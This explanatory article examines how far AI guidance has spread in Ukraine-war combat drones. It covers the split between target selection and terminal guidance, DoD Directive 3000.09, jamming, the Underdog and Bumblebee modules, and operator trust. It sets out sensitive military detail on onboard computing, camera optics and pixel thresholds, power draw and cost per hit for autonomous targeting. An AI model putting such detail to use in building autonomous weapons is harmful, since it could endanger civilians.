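# Why combat drones in Ukraine still leave the choice of target to a person

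## What it means for a person to choose the target

A combat drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or serves as one. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have come to depend on these aircraft, especially the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot flies into the target using the view from its camera. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put the drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a lower estimate of roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides.

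A growing number of these drones carry software that can steer them unaided over the last few hundred metres. Manufacturers and journalists often call these drones autonomous, although a person has usually already chosen what the drone hits.

### The steps of an attack

When a Ukrainian crew goes after a Russian supply truck, somebody has to search a stretch of road, detect an object on it, identify the object as a Russian truck, select it for attack, bring the drone to it, strike, and check afterwards whether the truck still runs. Selecting the truck is a separate step from identifying it, though the two are easily confused. Attacking a correctly identified truck can still be a mistake, for instance because it burnt out last week or stands beside a house with people in it.

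With an ordinary FPV drone, people do all of this. CSIS counts three to six people involved in a single hit: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the charge, and a commander who decides whether to attack. A second drone often films the result, because the explosion destroys the FPV drone's own camera.

Terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, is software that steers a drone over the last few hundred metres or more to a target a person has already chosen. The pilot still finds the target and marks it on the screen, which is called the target lock, and the software flies the rest of the way. The news site WhoWhatWhy watched The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, test such a system on an old Lada. The operator locked on, the drone dived by itself, and the operator broke off the attack just before impact to save the car for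 the next run. Breaking off requires a working radio link. Without one, nobody can call the drone back after the lock, so the pilot's choice of target is final.

A fully autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks a target after launch with no further human decision. People still decide whether to launch it, where to send it and which kinds of object its software should treat as targets, but no person chooses the specific object it attacks, such as a particular truck.

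| Step | Piloted FPV drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Fully autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Crew | Crew | Software, within an area people set before launch |
| Detect | Crew | Crew, sometimes with recognition software | Software |
| Identify | Crew | Crew, sometimes with recognition software | Software |
| Select | Pilot or commander | Pilot or commander | Software |
| Approach | Pilot | Pilot at first, software after the lock | Software |
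| Strike | Pilot | Software; the pilot can abort while the link holds | Software |
| Check the result | Crew, usually through another drone | Crew, usually through another drone | Crew, if another drone is watching |

The middle column is less clear-cut in practice because of automatic target recognition, software that finds objects in camera images and labels them by type, such as "truck" or "soldier". CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) found that the range of such software had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. One speaker in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»*, an October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, was delighted that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a box on it when a person may not see it at all.

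A pilot who accepts that box has still selected the target, though perhaps based on just a label and a few pixels. In battlefield tests, drones with AI also regularly failed to detect targets that good pilots spotted, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

### "Select and engage"

The best-known test for an autonomous weapon comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A weapon must therefore both select and attack targets to meet the test. A drone with terminal guidance alone doesn't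 meet it, because it attacks a target that a person has selected. The directive classes such weapons as semi-autonomous.

The Department of Defense's 2012 text required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft, if it lost its radio link, should not select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone that loses its signal while diving on a marked truck may finish the attack, but it may not switch to a different vehicle if the truck has gone.

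Here, "human in the loop" means that a person must approve the target before any attack goes ahead. Other writers use the phrase more loosely. A 2025 CSIS study applied it to arrangements in which operators can override the software, but being able to interrupt an attack is a much weaker form of control than having to approve it. Under the directive, a weapon that attacks unless a supervisor stops it is still autonomous. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the former Pentagon official Horowitz (2025) points out that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a rule.

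CSIS reported in 2025 that neither Ukrainian law nor official policy defined "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system", and that the armed forces used "autonomous" and "unmanned" more or less interchangeably. This makes it hard to tell from announcements whether people controlled the machines. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces carried out what they presented as the first fully unmanned assault, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv. They used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all of the machines by remote control.

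Percentages are no more helpful. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports Fedorov's announcement in 2026 that an interceptor, a drone built to destroy other drones, had automated 95% of the work of bringing down a Russian attack drone. The weapon's side of the American line depends on whether the remaining 5% includes the decision to attack.

The phrase "last mile" has the same problem. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) find that it is used both for weapons that make the final selection themselves, within limits that people set in advance, and for drones whose software takes over only when the operator loses contact. They also point out that weapons able to select their own targets have existed for decades. Missiles that home in on enemy radar are one example.

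The directive's definition may change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and no new text seems to have been published. In its 2026 paper CSIS argues that the definition should cover the software that commands a drone as well as the drone itself. Programs that merge sensor feeds and assign targets could one day select targets for a whole group of drones, none of which would look autonomous when examined individually. That is a fair objection to any test based only on the aircraft, but it matters less for the drones now attacking in Ukraine, because most of them still have a crew each.

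### Why jamming automates the approach first

An FPV pilot normally relies on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one sending back the picture. Jamming is radio noise that cuts a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, came away "a bit disillusioned", largely because of jamming, according to his essay, which Axe (2026) quotes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*. Hills and buildings can also break the link. A terminal guidance system called TFL-1, which Velhan describes in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres in case jamming or obstacles break the link.

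Software can take over at that point without choosing anything, mostly because the pilot has already chosen the target. The pilot needs the picture to find the target and decide on it. If the link fails only after the lock, the software just has to keep one patch of the image in the centre of the frame, which is much easier than working out whether the object there is hostile. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes machine vision in roughly these terms: the software memorises an image of the target and stays on it even if it moves, but cannot distinguish targets independently.

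Drones can still miss a target after locking onto it. The same study describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

The 2025 CSIS study estimated that automating the approach raised a drone's success rate from around 10–20% under manual control to 70–80% with autonomous navigation, so one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. Those numbers rest on interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, and a strike within a "reasonable radius" could count as a success. Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War was much less optimistic. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw", said it had trouble following moving targets, and added that FPV cameras could not recognise a target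 from 500 metres. The gain is probably real, but the fourfold figure seems to reflect a good system working in good conditions.

Fibre-optic drones offer an alternative to AI guidance for avoiding jamming, and they keep the pilot in control for the whole flight. They trail a thin cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. Both armies turned to them in 2024 and 2025, while machine vision was slow to mature. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%*. Such a fast move to cables by a large force suggests that AI guidance has not solved the jamming problem everywhere, although Axe writes that it has "largely solved" it.

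Automating the approach works only if the link between pilot and drone lasts long enough for the pilot to see the target and lock on to it. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of one Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line rather than beside the likely targets, so drones had trouble keeping contact from launch. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, expected the problem to get worse. In remarks that Euromaidan Press published in September 2025, Makarchuk spoke of planning for a front line with no connection at all between pilot and drone. In those conditions, an army has to control the drone by cable, send it to a point fixed beforehand, or let the software choose the target.

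Saving manpower is another reason to make drones more autonomous. A developer for the National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that with autonomous weapons one operator could run strikes on several targets at once. Ukraine's army is short of soldiers and needs three or more people for each FPV drone, so this may turn out to be a stronger argument for autonomy than jamming.

### How things stood in late 2026

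AI terminal guidance is now in large-scale use, although the Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that neither side had used AI drones at scale. In September 2025 Vyriy, a large Ukrainian drone maker, and The Fourth Law announced mass production of FPV drones with terminal guidance, as Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. Axe dates large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and to spring 2026 on fixed-wing drones, which hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* reported that evidence of large-scale use over the last 500 metres was growing in 2026 and that Russia was trying to catch up.

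Nobody seems to have published what share of all drones this is. The latest figures that allow an estimate are from CSIS for 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions and built nearly two million drones in all, a ratio of about one in two hundred.

The total has grown greatly since then. Ukraine's forces were due to receive three million FPV drones in 2025, according to UNN's *3 million FPV drones delivered to the Defense Forces in 2025* (2025). By January 2026 the country's factories could make more than eight million a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Neither figure shows how many of the drones carry guidance software. The share must be well above half a percent by now, but drones that a pilot flies all the way to impact are very likely still the majority. The best evidence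 for that is the National Guard's use of cables, though it covers only one force, and a drone with a cable may still have some AI on board.

Target selection has changed far less. In August 2026, Meduza's *NYT*, a summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, stated that both armies had used machine vision at scale only in the final stage, after an operator had chosen the target. According to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, Ukrainian military officials still said in October that people decide whether to use lethal force, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting close.

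There are exceptions, and some are no longer hypothetical. Near Chasiv Yar in 2024, Ukraine reportedly tested drones that chose their own targets, and Fedorov has said that its forces are testing such systems in occupied Crimea. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports from May 2025 of a Russian drone that detected, classified and selected targets without an operator authorising the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. Ukrainian investigators believe that a Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 chose its final target itself.

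Whether any of this counts as fielding a fully autonomous weapon depends on how strict the definition is, and one CSIS paper gives both answers. It states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The American test is less strict than end-to-end autonomy. A drone meets it if it flies a route its crew has loaded and then selects and attacks a target at the end. Based on the reports above, a few Russian drones probably meet this test.

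Few drones choose their own targets, even though software exists for each separate step. Part of the reason is technical. There are limits on how much computing power an expendable aircraft can carry and how much money is worth spending on it, labelled training images are in limited supply, and it is difficult to tell friend from enemy or a real launcher from a dummy. The other reasons concern how far operators will trust the software, which targets are simple enough to hand over to it, whether anyone can verify what it did, what happens to civilians when it is wrong, and who is responsible for the strike.

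## The Underdog guidance module: computing power, battery and cost

Underdog is a small module that attaches to an FPV drone and flies the last part of an attack. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes the module and sells it as an add-on for other manufacturers' drones, but builds no drones itself. Nazar Bigun, the company's chief executive, was leading a team of software engineers at a German start-up when Russia invaded in 2022. He later founded a volunteer group that built 200 FPV drones a month. Front-line pilots told the group that fewer of their drones were reaching their targets because Russian troops kept adding jammers, nets and cages. Bigun then turned to software that could finish an attack without a radio link.

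One simple explanation for why people still choose the targets is that a computer able to do it would be too heavy, use too much power or cost too much for a small drone. Modules like this are a good test of that explanation because they run on very little computing power.

### One attack, step by step

The reporter C. J. Chivers watched NORDA's staff test the module on farmland in western Ukraine and described the flights in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025). A test pilot called Janusz sat in a van with goggles and a hand controller and flew an unarmed quadcopter up to about 60 metres. Its camera showed a black SUV less than a mile away. He moved a square cursor over the SUV, and a window in the corner of the screen displayed a steadied close-up. He then selected "pixel lock", NORDA's name for the target lock, and let go of the controls. The drone went into a slow dive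 and within seconds had almost reached the windscreen. Janusz then took over again and turned it away.

The next dive began more than 150 metres up, as the SUV sped away along a road, and ended the same way. The driver kept turning for half an hour to try to escape the drone but never did.

At one point Janusz turned the drone until the van itself came into view, and the cursor briefly gave him the option of locking on to it too. The basic module follows whatever the pilot marks, and nothing in it rules out a target like the van.

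Chivers notes that the conditions were easy. The SUV drove slowly, in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way. The drone never lost sight of it, and there was no other traffic to confuse it with. The trial shows that the software can follow a lone car, but it is weak evidence that the software could follow a truck in a convoy or one that drives under trees.

Bigun told the technology news site itkey.media that NORDA sent its first samples to the front believing they were ready, then spent eight months fixing faults that nobody could have reproduced in a laboratory. Early modules could take over steering 400 metres from the target. By summer 2025, modules running the fifth version of the software could do so from 2,000 metres. By the end of that year NORDA had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 modules, equal to less than 2% of the three million FPV drones that Ukraine's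 forces were due to receive in 2025.

The initial 400-metre range was already useful because Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers. CSIS says these block signals within roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot can lock on at 400 metres before the drone enters the jammed zone. Onboard guidance also removes the delay in the video link, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A truck doing 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, enough for a pilot to steer at a place the truck has already left.

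But a longer reach has drawbacks. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h, a plausible speed, covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in about 72. A longer dive leaves more time for a civilian car to pull up beside the truck after the link has failed. The pilot also has to choose the target from further away, with a poorer view of it.

### Following a patch of image and searching a scene

Once the pilot has marked the SUV, the software only has to track it and steer. A basic tracker stores the patch of image under the cursor. In each new frame it compares that patch with the area around the last known position and takes the best match as the new position. A separate program turns the distance between that position and the centre of the frame into steering commands. CSIS found the same split in the guidance system of The Fourth Law, one of NORDA's competitors, where one algorithm tracks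 the target and another flies the drone. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the lock to the focus tracking that ordinary cameras have had for years.

Finding the SUV in the first place takes much more computation. The software has to search the whole frame without a stored picture of this particular car, so it has to check for any vehicle it has learned to recognise, at any size, from any angle and in any light. CSIS notes that real-time recognition means processing 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels, and calls this computationally very demanding.

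Searching a video frame for a target takes roughly a thousand times as much computing as following one already found, or more. For example, a frame 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high contains about 920,000 pixels. A tracker that checks only a square of 128 by 128 pixels around the target's last position processes about 16,000 of them, less than 2%. A simple tracker of this sort needs a few million arithmetic operations per frame, while the smallest version of YOLOv8, a free recognition program of the kind Ukrainian developers rely on heavily, needs about nine billion.

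Even then, the result is only a set of labeled boxes. Choosing a target means judging which vehicle matters most, whether it still works and who is near it, and much of that information isn't in the picture.

In practice, trackers also use some recognition, because plain patch-matching fails when the target's appearance changes, such as when a truck drives into shade. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one of the biggest improvements in the company's software was recognising a target as it passes through shadow or a line of trees. This makes tracking more reliable, but the pilot still chooses the target.

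NORDA is now adding the search step. According to InternetUA's *Українська NORDA Dynamics показала систему оптичної навігації для БПЛА* (2026), a forthcoming AI version of Underdog finds objects from nine classes and highlights them on the pilot's screen while the radio link holds. The pilot can switch between them and must approve one before the drone attacks. Bigun also said that NORDA's guidance for fixed-wing drones can lock on to moving targets from much further away than is usual for recognition models. He has a product to sell, but his claim fits the arithmetic above, and the optics are another reason to believe it.

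### How many pixels a truck fills

A camera with a viewing angle θ sees a strip of ground 2R·tan(θ/2) wide at a distance R. A vehicle of width s takes up its share of that strip, and so the same share of the image. If the image is W pixels wide:

pixels on target = W·s / (2R·tan(θ/2))

The table illustrates this for a vehicle 3 metres wide and a camera image 1,280 pixels wide. One lens has the wide 90° view that helps a pilot fly, and the other has a narrow 20° view.

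| Distance | Pixels across the vehicle, 90° lens | Width of view, 90° lens | Pixels across the vehicle, 20° lens | Width of view, 20° lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 6 | 600 m | 36 | 106 m |
| 500 m | 4 | 1,000 m | 22 | 176 m |
| 1,000 m | 2 | 2,000 m | 11 | 353 m |
| 2,000 m | 1 | 4,000 m | 5 | 705 m |

In the 1950s John Johnson, a researcher in the US Army's night-vision laboratory, measured how much detail observers needed to make out military objects on a display. Converted to pixels, his results were about 2 across the object's narrow side to notice that something is there, 8 to tell a truck from a tank, and 13 to name the model. Software has its own thresholds, but Johnson's give a sense of scale. By his standard, a person could tell a truck from a tank at up to about 240 metres with the wide lens and almost 1,400 metres with the narrow one.

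Differences in lenses may explain part of the disagreement between sources about range. The Ukrainian manufacturer who told the Institute for the Study of War that FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres was probably right about wide lenses. CSIS's figure of about a kilometre in combat is believable for a narrower lens or a better camera. Underdog's 2,000 metres must also depend on similar optics, since a wide-angle camera would give the tracker only a single pixel to follow. InternetUA adds that this range requires good weather.

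A narrow lens shows less than a fifth of the width that a wide lens does and, for an image of the same shape, about 3% of the area. This matters little for a tracker, because a person has already pointed it at the target. A drone that has to find its own target must either sweep the narrow view back and forth over the ground as it flies, or search with the wide view and risk missing anything beyond a few hundred metres.

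A sharper camera helps, but it requires more computing power. Tripling the image width to 3,840 pixels, with the height scaled to match, makes the truck three times as many pixels wide but gives the computer nine times as many pixels to process. Developers often shrink each frame before running the recognition program, which saves computing but makes distant vehicles even smaller in the image. Many FPV drones also use analogue cameras, which have poor resolution but, according to CSIS, remain common because they are cheap and reliable.

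One way around this is to put the good, expensive camera on a separate, reusable drone, so that the expendable attack drone only has to find a target that matches the pictures it has been sent. The Kyiv Independent describes a trial in which a V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, photographed a practice car from every side. It sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, whose software used them to find the car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered.

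### What a hit costs

An FPV drone flies only once, so any equipment added to it must raise the hit rate enough to justify its price. The simplest measure is the price of the drone divided by its hit rate. The table below uses the midpoints of CSIS's hit rates for the ordinary crew and the guided drone. CSIS's interviewees also said that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50% without automated guidance. The prices are round figures for illustration and exclude crews, explosives and the second drone that films the result.

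| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted, ordinary crew | $500 | 15% | about $3,300 |
| Piloted, very skilled crew | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
| With a $100 guidance module | $600 | 75% | $800 |
| With a further $250 computer for choosing targets, same hit rate | $850 | 75% | about $1,130 |
| The same drone if it never missed | $850 | 100% | $850 |

For an ordinary crew, the guidance module cuts the cost of a hit by about three-quarters. It would still save money with a much smaller improvement than CSIS's optimistic figures assume. If a $500 drone hits 15% of the time, a $600 drone with the module costs less per hit once its hit rate passes 18%. For the very skilled crew, the module has to raise the rate from 40% to more than 48%. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that, in one brigade's preliminary results, The Fourth Law's modules had raised the rate from 20%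 to 80%. Even a small fraction of that improvement would cover the module's cost.

The extra computer is much less cost-effective. Terminal guidance already leaves little waste to save, so the $250 computer could not pay for itself through accuracy. Even if the drone never missed, each hit would cost $850 with the computer, compared with $800 without it.

Supporters of automatic selection could fairly object that this sum leaves out attacks in which jamming cuts the link before the lock. In those attacks, a drone with terminal guidance alone hits nothing, so its cost per hit has no upper limit. An $850 drone that found and hit a proper target one time in five would cost $4,250 per hit, which is expensive but might be worth it where no piloted drone gets through. Automatic selection could also reduce the number of soldiers needed, and Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's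 FPV forces "by a factor of 100".

The gains from having software search for targets are harder to show than a better hit rate. A commander can count how many drones it took to destroy a truck, but nobody seems to have published a comparison showing how many more trucks a crew would destroy if software did the searching. Counting destroyed trucks also leaves out the consequences of choosing the wrong target, which may be one drone wasted on a burnt-out truck or harm that can't be measured in money.

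### Battery or price

The cheapest guidance modules cost far less than the drone's explosive and airframe. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's module, camera included, at $50 to $100, and the Kyiv Independent puts it at roughly $70. The company's TFL-1 is one of these cheap modules. NORDA's software runs on boards such as the Raspberry Pi Zero 2, a hobbyist's computer that weighs about 10 grams, draws two or three watts under load and sold for $15 at its launch in 2021. NORDA has to make its programs fit such boards, and Bigun told itkey.media that lightweight models were the right choice for the drone itself.

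The usual step up is Jetson Orin, a family of small computers that the American chipmaker Nvidia designed for robots. TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer* gives the speed of one version as 67 trillion simple operations a second. That figure matches the Orin Nano Super, which Nvidia launched in December 2024 as a $249 developer kit and rated at 7 to 25 watts. The largest Orin runs about four times as fast, draws up to 60 watts and cost around $2,000 as a kit. Competitors are reducing power use. ARK Electronics, which sells carrier boards for drones, advertises a SiMa.ai computer that fits the same socket as the smaller Jetsons and performs 50 trillion operations a second on less than 10 watts.

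Whether 25 watts is a lot depends on what the motors use. The least power that can hold a drone in the air is

P = √(T³ / (2ρA))

where T is the drone's weight in newtons, ρ the density of air and A the total area its propellers sweep. Take, as an illustration, a quadcopter with ten-inch propellers that weighs 4 kilograms with its explosive. The formula gives about 350 watts. Real motors and propellers waste roughly half of what they draw, so the battery has to supply about 700. A smaller drone with seven-inch propellers and a weight of 2 kilograms needs about 350 watts on the same assumptions.

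A Jetson running at full power would therefore add less than 4% to the larger drone's consumption and about 7% to the smaller one's. Carrying the computer takes more power than running it. If the computer, its carrier board and its cooling weigh 150 grams in total, lifting them takes about 40 watts on either drone. Together, the two effects would shorten a 15-minute flight to a little under 14 minutes on the larger drone and to about 12 and a half on the smaller.

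Losing a sixth of its flight time is a handicap for a small drone at the edge of its range. Technicians who work with AI-equipped weapons told The New York Times that many of these weapons already have short battery lives and flights. But the same computer also adds $250 to the price of a $500 drone. Fitting one to each of three million FPV drones would cost about $750 million, compared with $210 million for $70 modules. On these assumptions, price is a tighter limit than battery life for a ten-inch drone, and probably for a seven-inch one too, though battery life matters more for the smaller drone.

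This seems to conflict with *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The paper warns that powerful chips need batteries too heavy for small drones. That is true of the chips that run large AI models in data centres. An Nvidia H100, for example, can draw 700 watts, as much as the whole ten-inch drone uses to hover. Chips built for robots avoid the problem by doing far fewer calculations, as CSET also points out.

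Price is not a fixed barrier either, since it depends on who is paying. Khomenko reports in *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine's Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems* that the US Department of Defense funded a $50 million contract with the software company Auterion for 33,000 guidance modules. That is about $1,500 each, although the contract may cover more than the hardware. A $500 drone with such a module would cost about $2,700 per hit at a 75% hit rate, still less than the unaided drone flown by an ordinary crew. In July 2026, Auterion made a larger deal for its software, agreeing with the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPV drones able to strike moving targets, according to Breaking Defense's *Auterion, Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs* (2026).

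### What a small computer can already choose

A Swedish test in January 2026 showed that a drone with a Jetson can select targets, so a lack of computing power is not what keeps people in charge of the choice. The company Scaleout ran small detection models on an Orin Nano, the smallest Jetson Orin. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) reports that the drone picked and bombed its target with no human input. According to InternetUA's summary of a TechRadar article, the drone detected several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

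People still set the mission and its limits beforehand, pressed the start button and kept a pilot on standby with a live link, though the pilot never had to step in. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the software relied on a map drawn by a person. The test range was also controlled, with no civilian traffic, and Scaleout's list of target types consists of military vehicles such as mobile missile launchers and command vehicles. Still, by the American definition the drone selected and engaged a target, using a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Investigators have also found a Jetson Orin in the wreckage of the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

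The smallest YOLOv8 network needs about 270 billion operations a second to process 30 frames a second. The Orin Nano Super is rated at about 250 times that speed. No program reaches the rated speed in practice, but even a tenth of it would be enough to run a larger network or process a sharper image.

Cheaper hardware can also do some of this. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it had made object-recognition neural networks run efficiently on very inexpensive computers. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, sells a kit about the size of a bar of soap. The company says the kit detects vehicles and infantry on its own from a kilometre away. NORDA plans to combine Underdog with its recognition model and a navigation system that works without GPS, and expects to fly fully autonomous strike missions in early 2027.

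More computing power helps the software choose targets better. It can examine the full image instead of a shrunken one, check more frames before settling on a label, and run a larger network that confuses fewer tractors with trucks. But the gains are uneven, and extra power can't make up for a model trained on the wrong images. When Ukraine's defence ministry developed software to analyse drone footage, its team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one.

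Andriy Chulyk is a co-founder of Sine Engineering, which makes guidance modules and software for drones. He told the Kyiv Independent that Tesla had worked on self-driving cars for ten years with colossal resources and "they still haven't made a product that a person can be sure of". Sine was therefore not pursuing full autonomy. The newspaper uses the remark to introduce the limits on what a drone can carry, but it is better evidence that reliability is a limit. A car has room for a far larger computer than an FPV drone, and a battery that can easily power it. If reliability was still the obstacle for cars, a bigger computer on the drone would not remove it.

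The comparison is too strict in one way, because a car has to get nearly every journey right, while an expendable weapon can fail more often. An army can accept drones that miss a quarter of the time, as the cost figures show, but not drones that choose the wrong object that often, when some of those objects are its own vehicles or a family's car. Azhnyuk, who wants full autonomy, made a similar distinction, saying that one-off demonstrations were already feasible but "massive deployment" was a very different challenge.

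## The Bumblebee drone: what its operators trust it to do

Soldiers who fly AI-guided drones have to decide how much of an attack to leave to the software. Some of the fullest accounts of how they decide come from pilots of the Bumblebee, a small quadcopter. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, supplies it through a venture that has used several names, including White Stork, Project Eagle and Swift Beat. According to a sales pamphlet that The New York Times cites, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. Pilots told the newspaper they had flown thousands more since.

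The 13th Khartia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, which formed in 2022 to defend Kharkiv, is one of the units that fly the Bumblebee. As the pilot searches, the software draws green squares on the video around possible targets, such as soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones. Pilots say the software often marks possible targets before they have noticed them. The drone attacks only after a person has designated a target.

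The pilots therefore rely on the software to point things out and to fly the last part of the attack. They have much better reason to trust it with the flying.

### The warehouse at Borysivka

In 2025 a Ukrainian surveillance drone picked up signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, a tiny occupied village on the Russian border. A pilot attacked twice with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both attempts. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee.

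Lipa flew the Bumblebee over the internet, which lets a pilot sit far from the front. High above the village, he pointed its camera at the eastern side of one building. Bober checked the picture, then a digital map, and agreed that this was the target. Lipa locked on and flicked a switch to let the drone steer its own dive. On the way down it lost its connection with the crew, but it held its course, hit an outer wall and exploded while another drone filmed.

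The software's task was fairly easy, because a warehouse is large and doesn't move. The reasons for choosing this one as a target came entirely from the surveillance footage, the map and Bober's second opinion. Better recognition software would hardly have helped with that choice, since a camera pointed at a wall can't show who is behind it.

The film of the strike showed a hit, but not whether it had harmed any Russian soldiers. Lipa expected the team to move. Crews can see within seconds whether the drone flew where they sent it, but they may never learn whether that was the right place. That makes it hard to build well-founded trust in software that would choose the target itself.

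### A direct-hit rate of "over 70 percent"

The manufacturer advertises a direct-hit rate of over 70% with autonomous terminal guidance in its pamphlet. This is a sales claim, and The New York Times doesn't report the number of attacks or the test conditions behind it. The figure is believable because CSIS's interviewees gave a similar range for self-steering drones, though some of those interviewees were also selling software.

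The figure also measures only whether the drone flies into its target, so diving into a burnt-out truck counts as a direct hit. Nobody seems to have published how often the green squares mark something worth attacking.

Khartia's technicians are more guarded about AI weapons in general. The captain who brings new technology into the brigade and others who work with such weapons told the newspaper that the weapons are usually brittle, can do only a few things and hit less accurately than a drone flown by a skilled pilot. Brittle software works well in conditions like those its developers prepared it for but can fail abruptly in others. The captain compared the road to full autonomy to the stairs of the Empire State Building and said the current technology was on the first floor.

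This can be consistent with the 70% claim. Suppose a skilled pilot hits 80% of the time when the radio link holds, but jamming cuts the link on half of all flights. The pilot's overall hit rate is then 40%, in the middle of CSIS's range for highly skilled pilots. Software that hits 70% of the time with or without a link would be less accurate than this pilot when the link holds, but would hit far more often overall. With these numbers, a crew would do best to keep manual control where the link is good and hand over to the software where it expects jamming.

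The Bumblebee's record has other gaps. The versions flying in 2025 had no night cameras, so crews could use them only by day. Aleksandr Lyubimov, a Russian analyst who wrote a 49-page report on the drone, judged its weatherproofing inadequate. Crews save Bumblebees for important missions, mainly against artillery and supply vehicles behind Russian lines. Schmidt's team also seems to have picked some of Ukraine's best-run units to fly them. An average brigade working at night or in rain might get much worse results.

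### How crews come to trust it

Several brigades began combat trials in the winter of 2024–25. A test pilot who flew near Kupiansk in December 2024 described progressively harder tests against Russian positions and vehicles, with the manufacturer's engineers on call. One early attack hit the entrance to a root cellar where Russian soldiers were sheltering. In January 2025 a Bumblebee stopped a moving supply truck. In April two Bumblebees attacked an armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and heavy anti-drone protection. It drove on after the first hit, and the second immobilised it.

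Between flights, pilots told the developers which features worked and which didn't. The developers analysed mission data and released software updates for the crews to download. Serhii, a combat pilot and Khartia's chief technical consultant, said the first Bumblebees needed a professional pilot, but now the drone "can fly with a newbie". He had tested 15 terminal-guidance drones from different manufacturers and thought the Bumblebee was the best.

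Such comparisons matter because AI drones vary widely. Eight months after the Bumblebee stopped its truck, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) stated in its subtitle that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't hit moving trucks yet. A crew that learned on a weaker system would have good reason to distrust all AI drones.

Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, explains the distrust differently. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), an interviewer told him that manufacturers complain some units would rather do the job themselves. Tsvyok answered that people tend to be sceptical when they haven't yet seen AI solve their practical problems, and that visible successes would win most of them over. That may be true of units that have never tried the software, but it doesn't explain why Khartia's technicians,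 who have used a lot of it, still call it brittle.

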